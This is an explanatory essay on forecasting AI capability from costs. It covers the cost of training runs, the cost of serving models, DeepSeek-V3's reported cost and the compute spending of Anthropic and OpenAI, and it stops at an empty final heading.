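# Forecasting AI from Its Costs: Training Spend, Serving Costs and Predictions of Capability

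## How a forecast gets from money to capability

Cost-based forecasting means predicting the progress of AI from what developers pay for computing. The forecaster estimates how much a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic will spend on building and running large AI models, works out how much computation the money buys, and infers from that how capable the models will become or how many can work at once. This inference relies on scaling laws, which are empirical findings that a model's prediction errors shrink along a fairly smooth curve as developers train it with more computation and data.

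Two chains of reasoning carry the whole subject. The training chain is about how good a model gets. Training is the long computation that creates a model, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, and the chain runs:

spending on a training run × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms = effective compute → capability

The deployment chain is about quantity, that is, how many copies of a finished model can work at the same time:

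spending on running models ÷ cost of running one AI worker = number of AI workers

The arithmetic is easy, but the main difficulty is that any step can leave out a cost, such as the failed experiments behind a successful run or the hours an expensive chip sits idle.

### Why start from money

Forecasters can trace AI budgets through company accounts, investor documents and construction sites, but they have no schedule of next year's research ideas. They often use spending to estimate computing power too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, infers much of the developers' computing power from their spending and electrical capacity, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have.

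Spending also has a limit. A training budget of $1 billion that grew 2.5 times a year would pass $100 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy, in its thirteenth year. A forecaster has to assume that growth hits a limit before then, usually called willingness to spend, which is the most a developer would pay for a training run in a given year. That limit is no longer remote. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) put the trend in spending at nearly a tripling each year, which would bring trillion-dollar training runs by the end of the decade. By May 2026 the industry's capital expenditure on AI (capex, or spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centers rather than yearly running costs) was approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argued that a faster buildout would require "dramatic economic changes".

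### From dollars to effective compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP per dollar is how much computation a dollar buys. It depends on the price of chips, their speed, and how fully the developer uses them.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a rough starting point for converting dollars into computation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $30,000 and could perform around 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. That is about 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar of purchase price. Real training gets less computation per dollar because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and the buyer must also pay for cooling, networking and staff.

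For a run on rented chips, the conversion looks like this in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, starts at 10^25 FLOP. On chips with the H100's peak speed, at 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of that size needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. A chip's specification sheet doesn't list the utilization or the hourly price. Denain and Wu allow utilization from 15% to 35% and prices from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost anywhere from $12 million to $56 million.

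Published trends in FLOP per dollar usually don't account for utilization. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), but this figure is based on peak speeds and the price of the chip alone, excluding the rest of the server. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers shifted to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

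The next link is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods need a third of last year's FLOP for the same result, each FLOP now achieves as much as three did a year ago. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, or about fourteenfold a year.

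*GATE* combines hardware and software improvements into a single price. If a dollar of hardware performs H physical FLOP, and each physical FLOP is equivalent to S effective FLOP, then an effective FLOP costs 1/(H × S) dollars. Better software gets more effective FLOP from every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. This difference matters when modeling a company with a large stock of old chips.

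The last step, from effective compute to capability, requires the forecaster to assume the most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, measured by a metric such as a model's error in predicting the next word, from capability, meaning the problems the model can solve in the world. Scaling laws describe only performance, which improves continuously with compute, while capabilities may arrive abruptly. So a forecaster picks some measure of capability and fits a curve to it. A common choice is the time horizon measured by the evaluation organization METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, often 50%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) writes the link as Y = F(AC), where Y is the time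 horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and F is the curve.

### Growth factors multiply

Write D for the dollars that go into a training run and h for FLOP per dollar. Then

effective compute = D × h × A

and because the right-hand side is a product, its growth over a year is the product of the three yearly growth factors. Suppose spending grows 2.5 times a year and FLOP per dollar 1.4 times. Physical compute then grows 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 times. If algorithms also improve threefold, effective compute grows 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 times a year, and after four years it stands about 12,000 times higher.

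Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which shows how much each factor contributes. In this example, spending accounts for 39% of the growth, cheaper computation for 14% and algorithms for 47%. If spending leveled off and the other two factors kept improving at the same rates, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, and the 12,000-fold gain would take six and a half years instead of four.

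The rates for money and chips are close to those that *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found or used for models up to 2023. More recent growth has been faster. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute reported on the same page. The agreement is reassuring but partly luck, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020.

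Algorithmic progress has no such cross-check and is by far the least certain factor in the product. Published estimates for the early phase of training range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. A February 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. With that interval, effective compute in the example grows between 7 and 175 times a year.

A may also not be a single number. The essay describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An innovation of that kind improves efficiency more in larger runs, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from spending more, and a forecast that holds A's growth constant while spending slows would be too optimistic.

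### Which computation the money bought

"Spending on a training run" can refer to the costs of several kinds of computation, and much of the confusion in the field comes from mistaking one for another.

The final training run is the single large computation that produces a released model. Experiment compute is what the developer uses beforehand on trial runs, failed runs, smaller models and tests of new methods. Research compute is the sum of those two and covers everything except serving users. Inference, or serving, means running a trained model to produce output, for customers or for the developer itself. When a company uses its own models to write training data, the computation is inference, but Denain and Wu count it as research.

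OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that less than a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. An allocation share is the fraction of a developer's compute spending that goes to one use. Forecasts have to assume one, though only some state it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, assigns 35% of the leading company's compute to research experiments and about 20% to actual training runs.

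A forecaster who enters the whole research budget into the training chain, as if it had all paid for one final run, overstates the run's compute about tenfold. In the worked example, that is nearly a year of growth in effective compute. The reverse mistake, quoting the price of the final run as the price of developing the model, is tempting because it makes algorithmic progress look free. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments, though they concede that others may contest this. In their equations, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the growth of experiment compute. On that view, a forecaster who prices only the final run but still multiplies by three for algorithms is counting the gains from experiments without including their cost.

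Shares can also change over time, and a forecast then has to multiply by that change too. If a research budget grows 2.5 times while the final run's share of it halves, spending on the run grows only 1.25 times. Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimated used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though the company's budget was growing. A share of spending can also differ from a share of FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer operations.

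Even when the amount of computation is settled, the cost of a training run on purchased chips can be measured in more than one way. The chips outlast the run, so accountants charge it an amortized cost, which is the part of the purchase price that corresponds to how much of the chips' useful life the run uses. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value at the rate newer chips improve, so a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. By their formula, a three-month run on $100 million of new hardware has an amortized hardware cost of about $8 million. For GPT-4's training run, they give an amortized cost of $40 million and a hardware acquisition cost of $800 million. The amortized cost is useful for studying a model's economics, and the acquisition cost for judging who can afford to enter the business. A forecast that takes its starting point from one series and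 its ceiling from the other is unreliable because the two series measure different costs.

### From a serving budget to a number of workers

Training is a fixed cost. Once a model exists, the developer can copy it without training it again, but each use of a copy requires additional computation, and this recurring cost determines how many copies can run.

Developers usually sell model output by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Because models differ in how many tokens they use, the cost of a model's whole attempt at a task is a more useful measure than the token price. In a 2025 example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that comes to between $1 and $10 per task, or $8 to $80 for an eight-hour working day. A developer that spent $10 million a day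 on serving at those rates could run the equivalent of 125,000 to 1.25 million human workers. The tenfold range comes entirely from the number of tokens per task. The $10 is the price customers pay, which may be well above what the computation costs OpenAI.

Forecasters can also start from chips, which they usually count in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100. A Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Starting from an estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents devoted to inference, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. "Worker" here means only someone doing tasks the model can already do.

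Growth in this chain is the growth of spending divided by the growth of cost per worker, and it may differ from growth in the training chain or even in the stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Falling prices also speed this growth. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It also points out that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the price drop applies to last year's level of ability and may not help someone who wants to run this year's best models.

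The two chains are connected because developers can increase a model's capability while it runs, by letting it reason for longer or try several answers. *GATE* assumes that 10 to 100 times more inference can substitute for about 10 times more training, up to a limit. In one example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and allowed 100 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^31. If a forecast assumes the capability of the 10^31 FLOP model, the deployment chain has to count 100 times the usual inference for every worker that needs it, and the same serving budget then runs a hundredth as many of those workers.

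## Estimates of what one training run costs

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish the cost of a training run. The details that become public, through technical papers or the press, are usually the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. Outsiders estimate the cost from these details. The standard method comes from Cottier and colleagues. Their summary of the work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covers 45 models, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it was released, and estimates the cost of each in up to three ways.

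All three ways start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. If a developer discloses neither number, the estimator divides the run's FLOP by the speed the chips probably achieved, as in the GPT-4o example above. This can be fairly accurate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that its model V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million, 10% too low, from the model's size and a rule of thumb for how much data such a model needs. Its cost prediction was much further off, at $2.9 million against the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported, because the paper assumed a cheaper chip-hour. A careful outsider can often get the amount of computation about right, and most of the disagreement is about the price of a chip-hour.

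### Three prices for one run

DeepSeek-V3 is a good worked example because its chip-hours are public. The calculation below uses the formulas and average factors of Cottier and colleagues and assumes a price of $30,000 per chip, which is what an H100 cost. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower links between chips.

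The approach that Cottier and colleagues prefer is amortized hardware plus energy. A chip can't do anything without a server around it and a network between the servers, so the estimator adds those. A server costs on average 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it, and the network adds another 23%:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

For V3 that gives about $60,500 per chip, or $124 million for the cluster of 2,048. The chips had also lost value before the run began. The loss of about 28% a year that Cottier and colleagues assume is a continuous rate of 0.32:

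value at start = acquisition cost ÷ e^(0.32 × age in years)

amortized cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

V3's training took as many chip-hours as 318 chips running for a full year (8,760 hours). If the H800 had been on the market for eighteen months when training started, each chip was then worth about $37,000, and the run used up $3.8 million of the chips' value. Electricity averages 9% of combined hardware and energy costs, so including it brings the total to $4.2 million.

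The cloud approach is much simpler and multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment, since the quotes they requested from cloud providers suggested large customers pay well below the list price. At $2 per chip-hour, V3 costs $5.6 million, the figure DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's figure is therefore a notional rent, although its engineers wrote that they trained V3 on their own cluster. Across the dataset, Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high as amortization did. They consider the rental figures too high for many of these models, because developers often train on hardware they own.

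The full cost of developing a model also includes experiments and research staff. To account for experiments, Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute of the final run by 2.2, with a range of 1.2 to 4, though they had little evidence to base this on. Meta estimated that the total compute for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, was roughly twice that of the largest run. The international collaboration that built BLOOM, an open model, used about 63% of its compute on smaller versions. Pay for research staff, including company shares, makes up 29% to 49% of the full cost. For V3, the full cost is between $13 million and $18 million with the 2.2 multiplier, and between $7 million and $33 million across the full range of multipliers.

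| Method | What it counts | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware acquisition | Buying the whole cluster new | $124 million |
| Amortized hardware plus energy | Value the chips lost during the run, plus electricity | $4.2 million |
| Cloud rental | Chip-hours at $2 each | $5.6 million |
| Full development | Amortized cost with experiments, plus staff | $13–18 million |

Any of these figures is defensible as "the cost of V3". The last row is probably still too low for a company at the frontier. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 10% to 23% of research compute spending at three developers, which implies a multiplier of 4 to 10 rather than 2.2. Part of the difference arises because a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases.

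Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against spending records for only two models, OPT-175B and BLOOM. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental approach gives $1.5 million, 25% too low, and the amortized approach gives $700,000, 65% too low. The BLOOM researchers had a grant of about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, so its share of the grant was roughly $1.2 million. That lies between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. Both models cost a few million dollars at most, and nobody outside the AI companies has been able to run the same check on a frontier model.

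Cottier and colleagues give wide error bars for their estimates. For models trained on ordinary graphics chips, the true amortized cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. The uncertainty is greater for Google's models, because Google doesn't sell its TPU chips and so they have no price. For the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues started with a guess at its manufacturing cost ($2,200) and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip ($12,100). They took the geometric mean, which suits figures that differ by a factor of about five, and got about $5,200.

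### What the chip lifetime changes

Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 powers of ten a year, or by half in a little over two years. If the value falls faster, the run uses up a larger fraction of it, but this is partly offset because the chip is worth less when the run starts. Across their dataset, lowering the rate to 0.10 cut the average cost by 15%, and raising it to 0.18 increased the average cost by 10%. Even a rate of 0.30, which they tested as an extreme case, added only 30%.

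Accountants usually use a cruder method, spreading the purchase price evenly over a fixed life, which makes the choice of lifetime matter much more. Hardware for the same V3 run would cost $6.4 million with a three-year life, $3.9 million with five years and $2.8 million with seven. When a developer extends the official life of its chips, every model it trains looks cheaper.

Both conventions charge a run only for the hours it used, leaving out the time chips sit idle between jobs. The costs of all of a company's runs will therefore add up to less than the company spent on chips.

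### Where the money goes

Cottier and colleagues studied the development costs of four models in detail (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra). Hardware makes up 47% to 64% of the total cost, energy 2% to 6%, and staff the rest. The hardware share includes server components other than the AI chips, at 15% to 22% of the total cost, and the network between servers, at 9% to 13%, which leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the total for the chips.

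The staff share of the cost hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the list of contributors grew from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Leaving out equity lowers the staff share to between a fifth and a third. The highest estimate with equity included, 49%, is for Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues think it's unusually high because Google gets its chips cheaply and because the estimate of staff time is based on a list of 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

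More recent hardware data covers whole data centers rather than single runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical AI data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment cost $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate in May 2026. To add the upfront cost to the yearly one, Epoch AI converts it into equal annual payments that include a return on the capital. Each dollar spent on servers and networking becomes 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings becomes 13 cents, because buildings last longer. The total cost of ownership is then about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI attributes 60% of that to servers, or about $5.1 billion a year, which implies that servers made up roughly $21 billion of the original $38 billion.

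Electricity is again a small part of the total, at about $590 million a year, or 7%. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and 14% extra for cooling and other overhead. Doubling the electricity price would change the annual cost less than a one-year change in how long the servers last. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

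This estimate is for a hypothetical one-gigawatt site, typical of those that large American cloud companies own and connect to the grid. A training run that occupied the whole site for three months would account for a quarter of the annual cost, or about $2.1 billion. That figure ranges from $1.8 billion to $3.3 billion depending on the assumed life of the equipment.

### How fast the cost has grown

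From 2016 on, the amortized cost of the largest runs grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, according to the latest version of the paper by Cottier and colleagues. (Their 2024 summary gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.) Cost estimates based on rental prices are twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.6 times a year. This is the main reason to trust the growth rate more than any single cost estimate, since an error that doubles every estimate doesn't change the trend.

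The paper projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. This continues the existing trend, since GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million in 2023 would grow to $1.3 billion after four years at 2.4 times a year. Cottier and Rahman (2024) estimated somewhat faster growth in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, which works out to a factor of 2.8 a year.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's model database over time. It finds that the record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, after adjusting for inflation, which puts the most expensive known run near $400 million. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, gives a similar figure of about $500 million for current runs and projects that the next ones will cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

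A tenfold increase in a little over three years is only about a doubling each year, which is slower than 2.4 times a year and much slower than the 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI now reports for training costs overall. I would be careful about concluding that growth has slowed, because the record rises only when someone can estimate the cost of a more expensive run, and the companies most likely to have made one have the least reason to disclose it.

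The most reliable data comes from models well below the frontier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists figures that developers of open models have disclosed, including 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million hours on the newer H200 for Apertus-70B. At $2 an hour, those runs cost about $4 million and $12 million, or 40 to 120 times less than the $500 million estimate. Meta disclosed 30.8 million hours for its Llama 3 405B, which would cost about $62 million at the same rate. All higher figures are reconstructions, and an estimate for a current flagship model may be wrong by a factor of three without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

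### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek published V3's cost in a technical report on December 26, 2024, but for a month only specialists took notice. The figure became widely known after the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. McKenna (2025) wrote in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* on January 27 that the company had supposedly made R1 in two months for under $6 million, 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on its rival model o1. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, as investors reasoned that if a small company could match the leaders for so little money, the industry wouldn't need so many chips.

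The figure of under $6 million was real, but it covered only the official training of V3, a different model from R1. Of the 2.788 million chip-hours, 2.664 million went to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages used the remaining 124,000 or so, at a cost of about $250,000. R1 needed further training, and DeepSeek didn't disclose the cost of that until a later version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported it as $294,000, so "under $6 million" is about right for the two final runs combined.

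DeepSeek's figure was far too low as an estimate of what its models cost to develop. Its report had warned that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", ablations being trials that remove one component of a system to see how much it contributes. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimated that the pre-training experiments alone would have used two to four times the reported compute. The newsletter's writer had worked on an open model called Tülu 3, for which the team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the recipe. A cost figure like DeepSeek's would include only one of those runs.

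The company's fleet of chips was also far larger than the cluster that trained V3. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (*DeepSeek Debates*, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, with servers worth about $1.6 billion. The 318 chip-years used to train V3 would be 0.6% of what a fleet that size can do in a year. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, also used the chips. The estimate comes from industry analysts without access to the company's books.

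Some people then made the opposite mistake and treated $1.6 billion as V3's "true" cost. That figure is the purchase price of machines that went on to do other work for years, so only part of it should be counted toward V3. Interconnects' estimate of nearly $500 million for a year of DeepSeek's operations is closer to what a forecaster needs, though it's a rough guess and covers more than V3.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Dario Amodei, disputed the American side of the comparison. Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, and the essay argues for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down, but the argument about costs doesn't depend on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the American models that people compared with V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, far less than the billions reported in headlines. Amodei estimated that the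 cost of a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year. V3 came out most of a year after Sonnet was trained, and it was also weaker, which Amodei counted as another factor of two in cost. By those estimates, a model of V3's quality should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet, so $5.6 million was roughly what the existing trend predicted.

### Data, labels and practice tasks

Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that even their full development method omits the cost of acquiring training data. For text collected from the internet, this cost has mostly been low because developers have mostly not paid the writers. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the wages needed to have people write the training data from scratch for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wage rates, the total was between 10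 and 1,000 times the cost of training the model.

Kandpal and Raffel are arguing for compensation, hence the "should" in their title. Their figure is the cost of a purchase that nobody made, so it doesn't belong in a forecaster's total of past spending. It would become relevant if courts or legislators forced developers to pay. Even then, developers would negotiate a price for existing text, which could be far lower than the cost of commissioning all of it again.

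Developers pay for human work in the later stages of training, when experts write example answers, rank outputs and set problems with checkable solutions. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the major labeling companies' combined 2024 revenue with the compute cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the revenue was 3.1 times higher.

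I don't think this comparison supports the title. It divides the labeling companies' entire revenue by the cost of only the final training runs of a handful of released models. That revenue includes work for models that were never released and presumably for customers who trained none of the models in the comparison. If final runs were a tenth of research compute everywhere, as at OpenAI in 2024, labeling would cost about 0.3 times as much as research compute. That's still a large cost to leave out, but it's not the main one. Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold in a year, but they say that most of this growth comes from one company, Mercor, and that they don't expect it to last.

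Their two case studies have a different weakness. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of compute in its reinforcement learning stage, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It practiced on about 140,000 samples. Zhu and Kang calculate that human experts would have charged $14 million for them at $100 each, or 28 times the cost of the compute. But the $100 is an assumption, and MiniMax didn't say how many of the samples people wrote. The other case is a very small project, a model for database queries called SkyRL-SQL. Training it cost $360, and its 600 annotations would have cost an estimated $60,000, about 167 times as much. Annotation costs depend on the number of examples and compute costs on the size of the model, so I wouldn't expect that ratio to hold for a model thousands of times more expensive to train.

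There is little direct evidence on spending. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* estimates that the human data for fine-tuning a model costs $10 million or more. *A Stargate for Data* estimates that the industry pays outside data vendors roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' internal data work, and argues that this could grow more than tenfold by 2030. For comparison, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

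Developers increasingly need reinforcement learning environments rather than labels. These are software settings where a model can attempt a task, such as fixing a bug or filling in a form, and get an automatic grade. Developers pay staff or vendors to build each one, and estimates based on chip-hours leave out that cost. Using the environments is also expensive, because the model has to generate long attempts before it can learn from them, and chips do this inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Converting the FLOP of a reinforcement learning stage into dollars at the pre-training rate could easily understate its cost threefold.

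The cost of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, is the hardest to assign, because the computation for it happens outside the final run. DeepSeek used an early version of R1 to write some of V3's training data, so part of V3's cost belongs to a different project. Sometimes another company has borne part of the cost. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from, and the investor Gavin Baker argued during the January 2025 panic that DeepSeek probably couldn't have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models. In such cases, a low training cost partly reflects a competitor's earlier spending, and a forecaster who applies it to the leading company assumes that company will also have a competitor ahead of it to copy from.

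## What company accounts show about total compute spending

Company accounts show what a developer paid for all its computing in a quarter or a year, whatever the chips were used for, whereas estimates of single training runs are built up from the chips used. Forecasters need the company total because it sets an upper limit on what any one model can have cost, and because spending projections extend its growth rate.

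Until 2026, outsiders knew even the totals mainly from press leaks. In January of that year, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public and had to publish detailed figures. OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 leaked in June. On October 26, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and it added third-quarter results a week later.

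### Anthropic's bill in 2026

Anthropic reports an expense called "compute and infrastructure". According to Sacra, a firm that compiles data on private companies, this expense was $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. The third quarter accounted for $9.863 billion, which leaves $8.945 billion for the first half, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which implies about $3.3 billion for the first.

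| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

These quarterly figures are unaudited, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, still describes the prospectus as preliminary.

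The last row varies because Anthropic orders most of its computing long before it knows how much it will sell. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that it typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, and they compare it to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, Anthropic had enough demand to fill its capacity, most of which it had ordered in late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Revenue rose 144% while compute costs rose 64%. In the third quarter, it needed more capacity than it had ordered and rented the rest at short notice, and compute costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%.

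Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing, which attributes the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The $5.0 billion is the whole price of the short-term compute, about half of the quarter's bill, rather than the extra cost of renting late. Anthropic would have paid much of it under long contracts too. The quoted passage gives no figure for the extra cost, stating only that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more".

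The table allows a rough guess at how much more short-term compute cost. Anthropic would have earned $2.08 per dollar of compute again if it had spent about $8.2 billion in the third quarter, $1.7 billion less than it did. If the premium on short-term compute explains the whole difference, the premium was about 50%. However, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to 40%.

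Both numbers assume that Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter. This is doubtful, because without the $5.0 billion the third-quarter bill would have been $4.9 billion, less than the entire second-quarter bill, and a company growing this fast would be unlikely to shrink its long-term capacity. If the second quarter included some short-term compute, the premium was higher. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic divided its computing between research and customers the same way in both quarters.

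The premium matters for a forecast because it reduces how much computation a dollar buys. At a 50% premium, the third quarter's $9.9 billion bought only as much computing as $8.2 billion would have at contract prices. Converting the full bill into FLOP at the contract price therefore gives a figure about 20% too high.

### OpenAI's leaked statement

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published OpenAI's results for 2024 and 2025 from audited documents, which the Financial Times independently verified. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays the newspaper's own report, which gives the same totals for spending and revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, treats the results as "reported, not filed", which seems the right level of trust.

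OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. Cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver what it sells, was $7.5 billion, up from $2.65 billion.

The published figures do not list compute separately, and research and development includes salaries as well as chips. The closest substitute is what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI paid it $17.2 billion in 2025, half of its total spending. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of this under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, and the remaining $0.57 billion under marketing and administration. Zitron believes the research payments are most likely the cost of training models. If so, "training" has to include experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded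 from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs and serving.

OpenAI's audited figures for 2024 can be used to test that conclusion. Denain and Wu estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, at least $4.5 billion of it on experiments. Serving can't have cost more than the $2.65 billion cost of revenue, unless OpenAI recorded part of the cost of its free users elsewhere. If it didn't, experiments made up at least 59% of research and serving compute combined. The $5 billion estimate also fits within the $7.81 billion that OpenAI reported for research and development, leaving $2.8 billion for researchers' pay and everything else. This doesn't prove the estimate, but a reported figure below $5 billion would have contradicted it.

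Net losses are much less useful for estimating compute spending because they can include large charges that aren't spending on chips. OpenAI's net loss was $38.5 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's was $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Of Anthropic's loss, $94.3 billion arose because the company became more valuable. It had borrowed from investors under agreements that turn the loans into shares, and accounting rules count the rising value of those shares as a loss. OpenAI recorded a similar charge of $41.55 billion.

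OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. OpenAI's president gave this figure in testimony. It is a plan for the year and does not yet appear as an expense in any published account.

### How fast the totals are growing

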